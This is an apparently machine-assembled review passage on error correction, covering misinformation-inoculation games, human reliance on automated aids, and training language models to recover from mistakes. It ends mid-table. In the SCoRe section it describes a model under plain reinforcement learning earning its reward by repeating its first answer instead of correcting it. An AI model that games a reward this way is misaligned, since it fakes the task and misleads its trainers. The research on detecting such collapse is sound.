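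*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four new replications by teams of undergraduates, with 353 participants in total. Belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations after the game, and belief in true tweets fell by 0.51. The AUC didn't change. Even the people who played Tetris became slightly more distrustful the second time they rated the tweets, which may be a small prevalence effect, since three quarters of the tweets were false.

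The most impressive result in favour of the game came from India, where 1,002 people were better at telling real headlines from fake ones after playing it (d = 0.45). But everyone saw the two sets of headlines in the same order, one before the game and one after, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the experiment in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* with 150 Indian participants and the same headlines, but swapped the two sets for half of the participants. Discrimination didn't improve, and there was no significant overall shift towards distrust. The study had enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 reliably, but could easily have missed one of 0.1.

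Seabrooke and colleagues suggest several reasons why the game doesn't help more. It trains people to spot false news but teaches them little about recognising true news. The techniques it teaches people to watch for also appear in reputable newspapers, which can be highly polarised. And people often judge headlines by intuition, which explicit rules may not improve.

### Feedback on true items

Several of the games' developers replied with six experiments, reported in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024). They added a short exercise at the end of the games, in which players judged true and false headlines and found out whether they were right. A player who called a real headline misleading got a warning against being too sceptical, including the reminder that "sometimes a headline is just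 a headline".

The clearest results came from Harmony Square, a game much like Bad News. The table shows the average change in ratings on the seven-point scale.

| Version of Harmony Square | Change in trust in false news | Change in trust in real news | Change in the gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.38 | −0.36 | +0.02 |
| With feedback | −0.19 | +0.77 | +0.96 |

Without feedback, players lost almost exactly as much trust in real news as in false news, as the critics had said. With feedback, they told the two apart better, almost entirely because they trusted real news more. Their trust in false news fell less than it did without feedback.

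The developers couldn't randomly assign players to the two versions of the live game, so they compared people who played at different times. Two of the six experiments, both using Bad News, did assign players randomly. A week later, people who had received feedback generally rated true news as more reliable, and false news as less reliable, than people who had only played the game. Nine of the twelve practice items in the first of these experiments were false, so a high share of false items doesn't have to make people distrustful, as long as they find out when they have wrongly rejected a true one.

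It is less certain how much feedback helps. In the live version of Bad News, the gain in AUC was only 0.06 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.19 in another. It was not significant in a third experiment, which used a validated set of headlines. Leder and colleagues also did not test the feedback exercise without a game. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), in *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, tried to improve people's judgement by having them learn from examples of true and fake headlines instead of explicit rules. According to the later summary by Seabrooke and colleagues, discrimination did not differ significantly between the groups in that experiment.

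The developers also think the critics exaggerate the harm, because someone who lowers their rating of a true headline from 6.5 to 6 out of 7 still believes it. They add that in British regions, belief in false news was associated with lower uptake of COVID-19 vaccines, while belief in real news made no measurable difference. These are fair points about how much a small shift matters, but they don't show that the original games made people better at telling true news from false.

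The newest meta-analysis supports the developers. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people, much more data than the critics had. They found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more distrustful in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, says this moved him back towards thinking inoculation works. His main reservation is that all 33 experiments come from the developers' own research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more experiments with the same flaw doesn't correct it.

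The two sides may disagree less than it seems. A reanalysis of five papers could miss a small gain in discrimination that shows up across 33 experiments, especially if some of the training, such as the videos, works better than the original games. The disagreement about distrust is harder to resolve, because independent teams found it in their own data.

Distrust matters because people are not especially gullible to begin with. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 papers covering 194,438 participants and found that people are better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (d = 0.32). Most news people see is also true, so when suspicion rises generally, the false alarms it causes far outnumber the misses it prevents.

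### Letting people see an automated aid fail

A person using an automated aid, like a model continuing a prefix, has to decide whether to build on work that is usually right. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) taught 24 people to run a simulated process control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The participants who saw the aid give some wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice. People who followed false advice tended to be those who had checked least. The experiment was too small to show how much the training reduced the number of people who followed wrong advice, and the researchers concluded that it might not remove the risk completely.

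Someone who verifies an aid's diagnosis takes time to gather more evidence, and can then accept good advice and refuse bad advice more accurately. Someone who merely trusts the aid less will refuse more of its advice, good and bad alike.

This second reaction is common. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster.

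Nourani and colleagues (2021) found something similar with an AI system that recognised activities in cooking videos. People used it to check whether cooks had followed kitchen rules, and some saw its weaknesses first while others saw its strengths first. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors because they relied more on their own judgement, but they also underestimated what the system could do. Early failures thus seem to have made people rely less on the system in general, which helped on these tasks but could have made them less accurate with a system that was right more often.

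More specific training may avoid this problem. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) taught people where an AI model was strong and where it was weak. People practised on examples from each area, saw the right answer and received a rule about when to rely on the model. The training improved the joint accuracy of person and model by about 5% at spotting traffic lights in poor-quality images, but it did not help on a question-answering task. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether people refused more bad advice or accepted more good advice, but the training gave them a basis for doing both.

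### What this predicts for a learner trained on flawed material

If a learner gets credit for every right decision, whether to override or to keep, the best threshold depends on the flawed share p in its practice material. Under the bell-curve model of sensitivity and threshold, and with both kinds of error counting equally, it is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

When half of the material is flawed, c is 0. As p rises further, c falls below zero, and if everything is flawed, c has no lower limit, because a learner that objects every time is never wrong. The table applies the formula to learners with a d′ of 2 who keep their learned threshold when they move to work in which one context in twenty is flawed.

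| Flawed share in practice | Threshold c | Flawed contexts overridden | Sound contexts overridden | Right decisions at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.47 | 32% | 1% | 96% |
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 90% | −1.10 | 98% | 54% | 49% |

The learner that practised on 90% flawed material gets 93% of its decisions right in practice, so its trainer would have no reason to suspect a problem. But matching the share of flawed material in practice to the share in real work isn't best if misses do serious harm, because the learner that practised on 5% flawed material misses two thirds of the mistakes.

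Real learners won't follow the formula exactly. People usually move their threshold less than they should, and the results with feedback on headlines show that they can come to trust sound material more even when most of their practice items are false. The formula also assumes that learners get credit for leaving sound material alone. If the practice material contains no sound examples, or nobody scores the learners' responses to them, nothing in the training discourages false alarms.

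## Training a model to imitate corrections of planted errors

The simplest way to teach a language model to recover from mistakes is to show it written examples of recovery. A developer takes a correct solution and replaces one step with a wrong version of that step, an admission of error, and the correct step. The model then learns by imitation to write the admission and the correction. This takes less computation than reinforcement learning because the model doesn't have to generate large numbers of attempts during training. But it only works if a model trained to correct the developer's mistakes also corrects its own, and in the most careful test so far, the model mostly failed to correct its own mistakes.

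### How to plant an error in a solution

Wu and colleagues made the flawed multiplication of 1234 by 5678 with a program that changed one sum from 96252 to 106252, added an admission of the error and the correct line, and left the rest of the working unchanged. They masked the loss on the wrong line so that the model was not trained to produce it.

The planted errors should resemble real ones. To see what real errors look like, the researchers first trained models only on correct working and read their mistakes. In half of the planted addition errors, the program treats a column that adds up to 9 as 10, as in this example, or the reverse. The other planted errors replace one or two digits or add a small random number. The researchers chose the proportions of each type that gave a separate model the best final accuracy.

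They also used 4×4 Sudoku, in which each row, column and 2×2 box must contain the digits 1 to 4 once. The correct solutions fill a cell only when one digit is possible there. Half of the planted errors were invalid moves, such as a second 3 in a row. The other half filled a cell before the digits already placed determined its value. Both kinds were necessary, because models trained on only the first kind did not learn to correct errors.

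### Small gains in accuracy and poor recovery from natural errors

Wu and colleagues trained three small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. For each task, one copy of each model learned from correct solutions only. A second copy learned from a mix in which 80% of the solutions were correct throughout and 20% contained one to four planted errors with corrections. They tested both copies on 1,000 problems per task.

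Planting errors raised accuracy on four-digit multiplication by less than five percentage points. Qwen had little room to improve, since the copy trained on correct solutions already got 92% right, but Llama's copy got only 2% right and so had plenty of mistakes to recover from. On Sudoku, planting errors added about ten points for Qwen and Llama and nothing for Gemma.

The researchers then tested recovery directly. They cut solutions off just after the first wrong step and had the model with error training continue from there. Some of these wrong steps came from the planting program, and others were natural errors made by the copy trained only on correct solutions. The table shows how often the model flagged the error.

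| Model and task | Flagged planted errors | Flagged natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Even Qwen, which still flagged most natural errors in multiplication, corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the planted ones. It wrote the same wrong line again in a quarter of the cases it failed to correct. These results don't fit very well with Wu and colleagues' claim that models which flag an error without correcting it almost always repeat it. Qwen flagged but didn't correct 38% of the natural errors, and exact repeats account for at most 15 of those 38 percentage points.

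The test also counted only an admission on the next line, so a model that noticed the error three lines later was scored as a failure. This rule may make recovery look somewhat rarer than it was, but it applied equally to planted errors, so it doesn't obviously explain the gap.

### Why natural errors are harder

Wu and colleagues checked whether the program had planted errors unlike the models' natural ones. For multiplication, they collected 100 solutions with natural errors and had the program generate 10,000 wrong versions of each failed step. The exact natural error was among them 95.3% of the time for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama. This is a weak test, because one match in 10,000 is enough to pass, but the program produced some errors much more often. For 70% of Qwen's errors and 30% of Gemma's, it produced the exact wrong line more than 15% of the time. They did not run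 this check for Sudoku, where Qwen's ability to flag errors fell most.

Their explanation is that natural errors depend on context. The program plants errors at random steps, whereas a model makes them at particular steps with particular numbers. For example, a model that tends to mishandle long runs of carries can still catch an error planted in an easy sum by working out the right result. But when the model itself has just mishandled a long run of carries, its own calculation agrees with the wrong line, so it has no evidence of an error. Even if it flags the line, it is likely to write the same result again.

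Earlier work on school mathematics problems supports this account. Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained small models on such problems and found that many of their mistakes were systematic, not a result of random sampling. Researchers could detect some of these mistakes in a model's internal states before it wrote the first step of its solution.

Wu and colleagues' comparison doesn't fully separate the kind of error from the difficulty of the step. A more decisive test would plant errors at the same steps where the model makes its own mistakes. If the model still caught the planted errors, the wording of the errors would matter more than their position.

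The researchers did examine several other explanations:

- **Checking may be too hard.** Checking a sum is about as hard as doing it. In Sudoku, checking a move against the rules is much easier than finding one, and the gains were indeed larger for two of the models. But recovery from natural errors was still poor.
- **The model may be stuck on its most probable answer.** Sampling with more randomness did not significantly change how often models corrected errors. It helped Llama flag more of them, but not correct them.
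- **The corrections may carry too little weight in training.** Counting the admission and the correction up to twice as heavily made little difference.
- **A language model might write better errors than a program.** In early trials, the language model often announced that it was making a mistake, or made implausible ones.

They also suggest that a model may learn to calculate and to check separately, without learning to use the result of the check to change the calculation. They did not look inside the models to test this. They also did not train these models with reinforcement learning, so they base their conclusion that reinforcement learning is better at producing self-correction on other people's results.

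*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports more favourable results for imitation. It measures a "blind spot", in which a model fails to correct an error in its own turn although it can correct the same error in a user's message. Fine-tuning on examples of errors and corrections reportedly reduced the blind spot by 76%. The blind spot shrank on mathematical tests even though over 98% of a sample of those examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the habit of correcting can spread from one subject to another. But the benchmark puts ready-made errors in the model's turn, and Wu and colleagues' models were also good at correcting errors that someone else had put there.

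### An earlier success with errors in pretraining

Planted errors had worked much better in an earlier study from the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.2 (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). Ye, Xu and colleagues put the errors into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model starts with random settings.

Their program generated problems about quantities that depend on one another. For example, to find the number of backpacks at Central High, the model needs the number of film studios at the school and the number of backpacks in each. The arithmetic is deliberately easy, so the usual mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on. At the start of each solution step, the program planted such a mistake with a fixed probability, called the retry rate. It wrote the name of a quantity that the model could not compute yet, then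 a marker meaning "go back", and then the correct step.

The models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations and tested on problems with up to 23. On the longest problems in one version of the test, a model trained only on correct solutions got 78% right. Training at a retry rate of 0.5 raised this to 94.8% with a loss mask and 93.6% without one. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so those trained with planted errors did better even though their training data contained fewer problems.

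A model trained without a mask mostly doesn't copy the mistakes, because there are usually many more wrong continuations than right ones. Suppose two quantities are ready and eight are not. At a retry rate of 0.5, each ready quantity comes next 25% of the time and each unready one about 6%, so a model that picks the most probable continuation will choose a correct one.

### Recovery or fewer mistakes

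At a retry rate of 0.2, the models rarely used the go-back marker in tests, averaging fewer than 0.3 uses per problem even on long problems. At a rate of 0.5, they averaged two to four uses without masking and fewer with it. The slides for *Physics of Language Models* say that models "almost never retry", which describes the lower rates better than 0.5.

If the models seldom went back, they may not have learned to recover from errors. Every planted error marks a quantity as not ready, which correct solutions never do directly. A model could use this information to choose better steps in the first place, and would then make fewer mistakes without getting better at repairing them.

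An experiment with fake mistakes supports the same conclusion. Ye and colleagues inserted a later step of the solution too early and marked it as an error without checking whether it was one. Some of these steps would have been valid where they were inserted. Accuracy on the longest problems still rose from 78% to 91% at a retry rate of 0.2. The labels don't reliably show which steps need repair, but they teach a model not to skip ahead. At a retry rate of 0.5, accuracy fell to 61%, so wrongly marking sound steps as errors did great harm once it was common.

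However, the low number of retries doesn't rule out recovery as a cause of the higher accuracy. At a retry rate of 0.2 with no mask, the model solved about 92% of the longest problems, 14 more per hundred than when trained only on correct solutions. Even 0.3 retries per problem would be 30 per hundred problems, enough to account for all 14. But the models retried most in solutions that ended up wrong, so many retries didn't lead to a correct answer. Blocking the go-back marker during a test would help show how much of the gain comes from using it.

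Another of their experiments shows that noticing a mistake was not the main difficulty. A model trained only on correct solutions already carried information about which quantities were ready, which a small add-on could read with 99% accuracy. When the add-on signalled an error, the software deleted the step and had the model randomly sample another. This raised the model's accuracy only from 78% to 80%. Even a perfect detector raised it by about seven points. Like the models that Wu and colleagues trained, these models often needed a different idea, which retrying the same step didn't supply.

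### Whether fine-tuning is too late

Ye and colleagues also tried adding planted errors after pretraining on correct solutions. They mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. According to their slides, accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 78% to 83% at best, and the smallest versions of LoRA lowered it to about 65%. They concluded that developers should include errors and corrections in pretraining, and strongly discouraged leaving them until fine-tuning.

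That advice is stronger than their results, which show only that a small adjustment was not enough for these models. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's settings, did work when there was enough data. At a retry rate of 0.2, it brought accuracy on the longest problems to 88%, compared with 92% for planting errors from the start. But it used as many tokens as the original pretraining, so they regard it as additional pretraining.

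Imitating corrections can be enough elsewhere. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 4×4 Sudoku, using a compressed form of LoRA. Their method raised the share of puzzles solved by 17 percentage points on a mixed set and 18 on the hardest puzzles, compared with fine-tuning on correct solutions alone. Wu and colleagues had gained at most ten points on puzzles of the same size.

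In their method, by contrast, the model itself tries possible moves, a program checks them, and failed attempts become training examples. The model learns to name the step it should return to, and the software then deletes everything after that step. A model that can no longer see its mistake may repeat it, so the software can leave a short note on what failed and why. The training data also included the model's successful attempts, which the comparison model didn't get, so training on failures may not explain the whole gain.

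*LogicTrack* (2026) builds training examples from reasoning steps that a logic checker has rejected. It keeps a rejected step only if everything before it is correct, so the error the model has to repair is the most recent step. It also mixes in solutions with no errors.

### Restarting from the model's own failed attempts

*Reflective Recovery* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own errors instead of planting new ones. The model tries each of 3,000 hard mathematics problems eight times. The researchers cut each wrong attempt off halfway and have the model continue from there five times. They keep the continuations that reach the right answer and fine-tune the model on them, computing the loss only on the continuation.

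The baseline is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model on an equal number of its own correct attempts. The table shows the percentage of problems that two reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1 solved.

| Model and training | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Minerva (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 30.0 | 37.6 | 34.4 |
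| Trained on correct attempts | 34.7 | 46.7 | 35.0 |
| Trained on rescued attempts | 37.5 | 47.8 | 36.5 |
| 14 billion parameters, before training | 40.0 | 43.8 | 48.3 |
| Trained on correct attempts | 43.3 | 47.4 | 53.1 |
| Trained on rescued attempts | 45.3 | 50.7 | 55.3 |

Most of the improvement came from training on correct attempts. The smaller model gained 10.2 points on Minerva, 9.1 of them from correct attempts alone. The remaining gain is small but consistent, and it extends to programming problems even though all the training problems were mathematical. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a difference of 2.8 points amounts to less than one problem, averaged over 32 tries at each.

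Recovery may not have produced this advantage. Nobody checked whether the first half of a failed attempt contained a mistake. If the first mistake came in the second half, the training example is a correct solution with its first half masked. Rescued attempts also come from problems that the model sometimes fails, whereas many correct attempts come from problems it solves easily. The model may have benefited from training on harder problems, whether or not the prefixes contained mistakes.

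Chen and colleagues claim that their method keeps improving with more data, while training on correct attempts does not. The smaller model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 35.3% to 30.0% when they increased the number of correct attempts from 8,000 to 10,000. With 10,000 rescued attempts, it reached 43.3%, but that set included a second round of rescues of cases where the first round had failed. With first-round data only, the score fell from 40.0% to 33.3% over the same increase, so using rescued attempts was not enough to prevent a decline.

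Cutting attempts off three quarters of the way through instead of halfway raised the score on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to 60.0%, but lowered scores on most of the other tests. Training on 4,000 correct attempts and 6,000 rescued ones gave slightly better results on four of five tests than training on 10,000 rescued ones, which is a reason to keep correct attempts in the training data.

The trained model also used more self-critical phrases. On AIME 2024 it wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for the model trained on correct attempts, and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 29. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence of real error correction. However, they didn't count how often the model had actually been wrong, and a model that needlessly questioned correct steps would use the same phrases.

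### Preferring the correct step to the planted error

Planted errors can also serve as examples of what not to write. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, one better and one worse. For each pair, the loss is

L = −log σ(β[log(p₊ / q₊) − log(p₋ / q₋)])

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the better and worse text, and q₊ and q₋ are the probabilities that a frozen copy from before training gives to the same texts. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in p₊ and p₋. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the worse text to the better one.

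Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, used planted errors in a method they call RISE. They found that about three quarters of the mistakes made by Qwen2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, were slips within a sensible step, such as a miscalculation or a missing term. So they had the model plant such slips in its own correct steps, changing only around ten tokens in each. They then trained it on pairs of a correct step and its altered version, and on pairs of complete right and wrong solutions.

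Because the two steps are nearly identical, training can reduce the loss while making both less probable. To prevent this, the researchers add an ordinary imitation loss whenever the correct text becomes less probable than it is under the frozen copy.

RISE raised Qwen2-7B's accuracy from 52.2% to 59.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 85.4% to 88.4% on the easier school problems of GSM8K. The 72-billion-parameter version gained only 1.0 point on MATH, and there was no gain on AIME 2024, where slips were not the main difficulty. RISE never trains a model to continue from a mistake, so it teaches the model to avoid errors, not to recover from them. Training with planted errors can therefore raise accuracy substantially even if the model learns nothing about repairing them.

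*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) introduces Self-Fix Step-DPO, a newer method that trains a model in two stages to avoid errors and to repair them. In the first stage, the model learns to prefer a correct next step over a wrong one. In the second, the wrong step is already in the context, and the model learns to prefer a continuation that admits the error and gives the correct step over one that builds on the mistake.

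Across seven models, accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K, or by 1.4 and 0.9 points when a stronger model also explained each error. Some gains on less familiar tests were larger, but the second stage didn't always produce them. On a set of Chinese university entrance problems, one model went from 57.4% to 68.3%, but the first stage alone had brought it to 67.0%.

However, the second stage doesn't work well alone. One version of Qwen2-7B scored 53.9% on MATH before this training, 55.6% after both stages, and 53.1% after the second stage alone. This fits the idea that a model has to be able to find the right step before practicing repair can help it.

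The researchers also compared their method, Self-Fix Step-DPO, with LEMMA, which fine-tunes a model to imitate 88,900 examples that include errors and corrections. When both methods were applied to the same Llama model, the LEMMA version flagged 49.9% of the wrong steps and the Self-Fix Step-DPO version flagged 33.2%. But the LEMMA version scored 48.5% on MATH, below the 50.4% the model scored without either method, while the Self-Fix Step-DPO version scored 51.0%.

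One of their examples shows how a model can flag more errors and still do worse. Eleven players each pass a ball to each of the ten others three times, which makes 330 passes. The model trained with LEMMA first got 165, then correctly worked out 330, but wrote "Wait a second" and went back to 165. This is overcorrection, although a single example can't show how often it happened.

### What could explain the different results

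The studies disagree partly because they used different tests. Wu and colleagues measured recovery from natural errors, whereas most of the other studies mainly measured final accuracy, which also rises if a model makes fewer mistakes. RISE and the fake mistakes in pretraining raised accuracy, but this may have involved little or no recovery. These gains are therefore compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that imitation teaches models to repair planted errors but few natural ones.

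The tasks differ too. In Ye and colleagues' problems, nearly every natural mistake is a step taken too early, as are the planted ones, and a model can recognise such a mistake by looking back at what it has already computed. In long multiplication, a model has to redo a sum it has just got wrong to find the mistake. Planted errors are probably most useful when a model can check a step by a different method from the one that led to the mistake.

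Training on the model's own errors seems to help, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues and Beresnev and colleagues both got better results from training on such errors than from training on correct solutions, but the training sets being compared also differed in other ways, such as the difficulty of the problems or the number of successful attempts. Neither team trained a second model on outside errors with everything else held constant.

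The amount of training and the model's ability also matter. Ye and colleagues needed a lot of data to teach repair to models that had seen only correct solutions, while Beresnev and colleagues needed much less with a larger model that had already gone through general pretraining. Wu and colleagues used smaller models than Beresnev and colleagues did, and trained them for only 10,000 updates of four examples each. Larger models or longer training might have given better results, but in some cases the models scored nearly perfectly on planted errors, which suggests that they had already learned what the examples could teach them.

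## Reinforcement learning from the model's own failed attempts

In imitation training, someone has to supply the corrections. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own corrections, and a program checks only whether the final answer is right. The model can therefore practise on the mistakes it currently makes, and it also learns from corrections that fail. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on continuations of wrong attempts, they discarded every continuation that went wrong again. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, would instead train the model to make those continuations less likely. However, the first researchers to try reinforcement learning for this purpose found that a model can often earn the reward without learning to correct anything.

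### Two attempts at the same problem

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SCoRe, an early success from Google DeepMind. The model answers a question, reads a warning that its solution might contain an error, and answers again. Nobody tells it whether the first answer was right. In one example, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7, and it worked out the product, 192, but gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, which leaves the same remainder, and correctly got 3.

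Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of competition problems on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second, because it changed far more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

Imitation didn't help much. After the model was fine-tuned on wrong answers paired with right ones, its second attempts were only 1.8 points better than its first. As this training went on, the model got better at correcting first attempts written by the original model and worse at correcting its own new ones. This resembles the gap that Wu and colleagues found between planted and natural errors.

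Kumar and colleagues then tried ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct second answer. The first and second answers both improved, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model increasingly gave the same answer twice. The model could earn this reward either by correcting a bad first answer or by giving its best answer immediately and repeating it, and both strategies work equally well on the training problems.

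SCoRe prevents this collapse in two stages. The first stage maximises

r₂ − β × KL

where r₂ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. KL measures how far the model's first attempts have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the size of this penalty. The model gains little by improving its first attempt, so it has to learn to write a second attempt that differs from the first.

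In the second stage both attempts earn a reward for being right, and the second also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), with α set to 10. The second attempt then earns these amounts:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −10 |

Training doesn't reward the model for failing the first attempt on purpose, because the bonus affects only the tokens of the second attempt. The tokens of the first attempt get credit only for their own answer.

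The next table shows the results as percentages of problems. The mathematics model is Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the programming model is Gemini 1.0 Pro.

| Test | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Rescued | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Mathematics, after SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Programming, before training | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
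| Programming, after SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction in mathematics by 15.6 points. Before training, the model's second attempts scored 11.2 points lower than its first; afterwards, they scored 4.4 points higher. Changing fewer right answers to wrong ones accounts for 14.4 points of the improvement, and correcting more wrong answers for only 1.2. First-try accuracy also rose, which left fewer wrong answers to correct, and the share of them that the model corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%. In programming, the share of problems corrected on the second attempt nearly doubled, while first-try accuracy fell slightly.

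Training on fresh errors also mattered. When the model no longer trained on first attempts it had just written, the gain between attempts fell from 4.4 points to 0.2. Leaving out the first stage or the bonus reduced the gain less, to 2.2 and 2.6 points respectively.

Google has not published the sizes of these Gemini models. The team also tried SCoRe on Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion parameters. Its first-try accuracy rose from 16.8% to 23.0%, but a second attempt added only one more percentage point.

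### Simpler ways to get a second attempt

The collapse happens partly because the model isn't told whether its first answer was right. In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model between one and five attempts at each question. If an answer was wrong, they told the model so and let it try again until it answered correctly or ran out of attempts. Repeating a wrong answer earned no reward, so ordinary single-stage reinforcement learning was enough.

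With a second attempt, the model's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 52.5%, while that of a model trained on single attempts rose only from 42.3% to 43.2%. The training clearly improved the model's ability to repair mistakes, but gave it no practice in noticing them. The model also could not change a right answer to a wrong one, because it was never asked to reconsider a right answer.

The evidence on first-try accuracy is weaker. The multi-attempt model averaged 45.4% over five benchmarks, against 43.5% for the other model. It was ahead on the two smallest benchmarks, by about two problems on one and four on the other. It was behind on two of the three larger ones.

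*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines imitation with reinforcement learning. The models first imitate solutions that alternate attempts with checks, with a loss mask so that they are not trained to produce the wrong attempts. Reinforcement learning then strengthens this habit. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, accuracy on competition problems rose from 48.0% to 49.6% after imitation and to 55.0% after reinforcement learning on the final answer. The best-known result is a larger rise, from 51.0% to 81.6%, for a mathematical model with 7 billion parameters. But the same model reached 80.2% by imitating an equal number of long solutions from a stronger model, so most of that rise did not depend on this method. All these figures are for the model's first response, within which it finds and repairs its mistakes.

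*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) groups SCoRe and S2R as "trajectory repair". It also describes PAG, in which the model checks its first answer and writes a second only if it finds an error. This removes many opportunities to change a right answer to a wrong one.

### Starting partway through a wrong answer

All these methods let the model finish a wrong answer before it tries to repair anything. In failure-prefix conditioning, by contrast, Kim and colleagues place the model partway through a wrong answer and reward it for finishing correctly. They prefill the opening of the answer at the point where the model's reasoning normally starts. The algorithm has five steps:

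1. The model answers every training question 128 times, and the researchers keep the questions it gets right 121 to 127 times.
2. For each of these questions, they take one of the rare wrong answers.
3. They cut it off at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, which gives nine prefixes.
4. The model continues each prefix 32 times. They keep the prefix from which it reaches the right answer closest to half of the time.
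5. They train the model on the question plus this prefix. It writes sixteen continuations, each of which earns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

A success rate of one half is chosen because it maximizes the spread of the rewards. If the model succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation of its reward is √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.22 when p is 0.95 and peaks at 0.5 when p is 0.5.

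The spread matters because a question's influence in GRPO depends on p, the share of its answers that are right. In a large group of answers, each right answer gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). Multiplying this by p gives the total push towards right answers, √(p(1 − p)), and the total push away from wrong answers is equally large. A question with p at 0.5 therefore has about 2.3 times the influence of one with p at 0.95.

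Kim and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant that in its original form doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, the total push is p(1 − p), which also peaks at p = 1/2, and the ratio is more than five to one.

This argument concerns only the strength of the training signal, so it implies that a new question the model solves half of the time should be as useful as an old question with a misleading prefix. Kim and colleagues therefore tested both.

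### Gains in accuracy and in recovery

The model was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with only 1.5 billion parameters. It solved 2,455 of the 7,500 mathematics training questions in all 128 attempts, so those questions had no wrong answer to cut into a prefix. Another 2,147 met the condition for failure prefixes. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, where the model started from the question alone.

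| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 questions, no prefixes | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 questions, no prefixes | 40.7% |
| 2,147 new, harder questions | 44.0% |
| The 2,147 questions with failure prefixes | 44.5% |

Failure prefixes let the model learn from questions that had become almost useless for ordinary training. They worked about as well as training on harder questions, and the half-point difference disappeared in a fairer comparison. Harder questions need longer answers, which the original length limit sometimes cut off. With a higher limit, training on harder questions gave 44.4%, and training with failure prefixes gave 44.3% when the prefix counted towards the limit.

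The target success rate does not have to be exact. Aiming for 25% or 75% gave 44.2% and 43.9%, which fits the theory, since the standard deviation at those values is still 87% of its maximum. Cutting every wrong answer at the halfway point, without measuring success, gave 44.3%. This avoids the search for the right cuts, which had taken 1.94 billion tokens. Finding the rare wrong answers had taken another 3.32 billion, though the researchers estimate that stopping early on most questions would reduce this by four fifths.

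Adding the 2,898 questions that the model didn't already solve reliably lowered the average to 42.3%, a result that is hard to explain. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model soon mastered many of these questions, which then diluted the training, but they didn't test this.

To measure recovery directly, the researchers took 131 questions that every model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Each model then continued from the first 30% of one of its own wrong answers.

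| Training | Accuracy from the question alone | Accuracy after 30% of a wrong answer | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 12.0 |
| The 2,147 questions, no prefixes | 51.9% | 38.8% | 13.1 |
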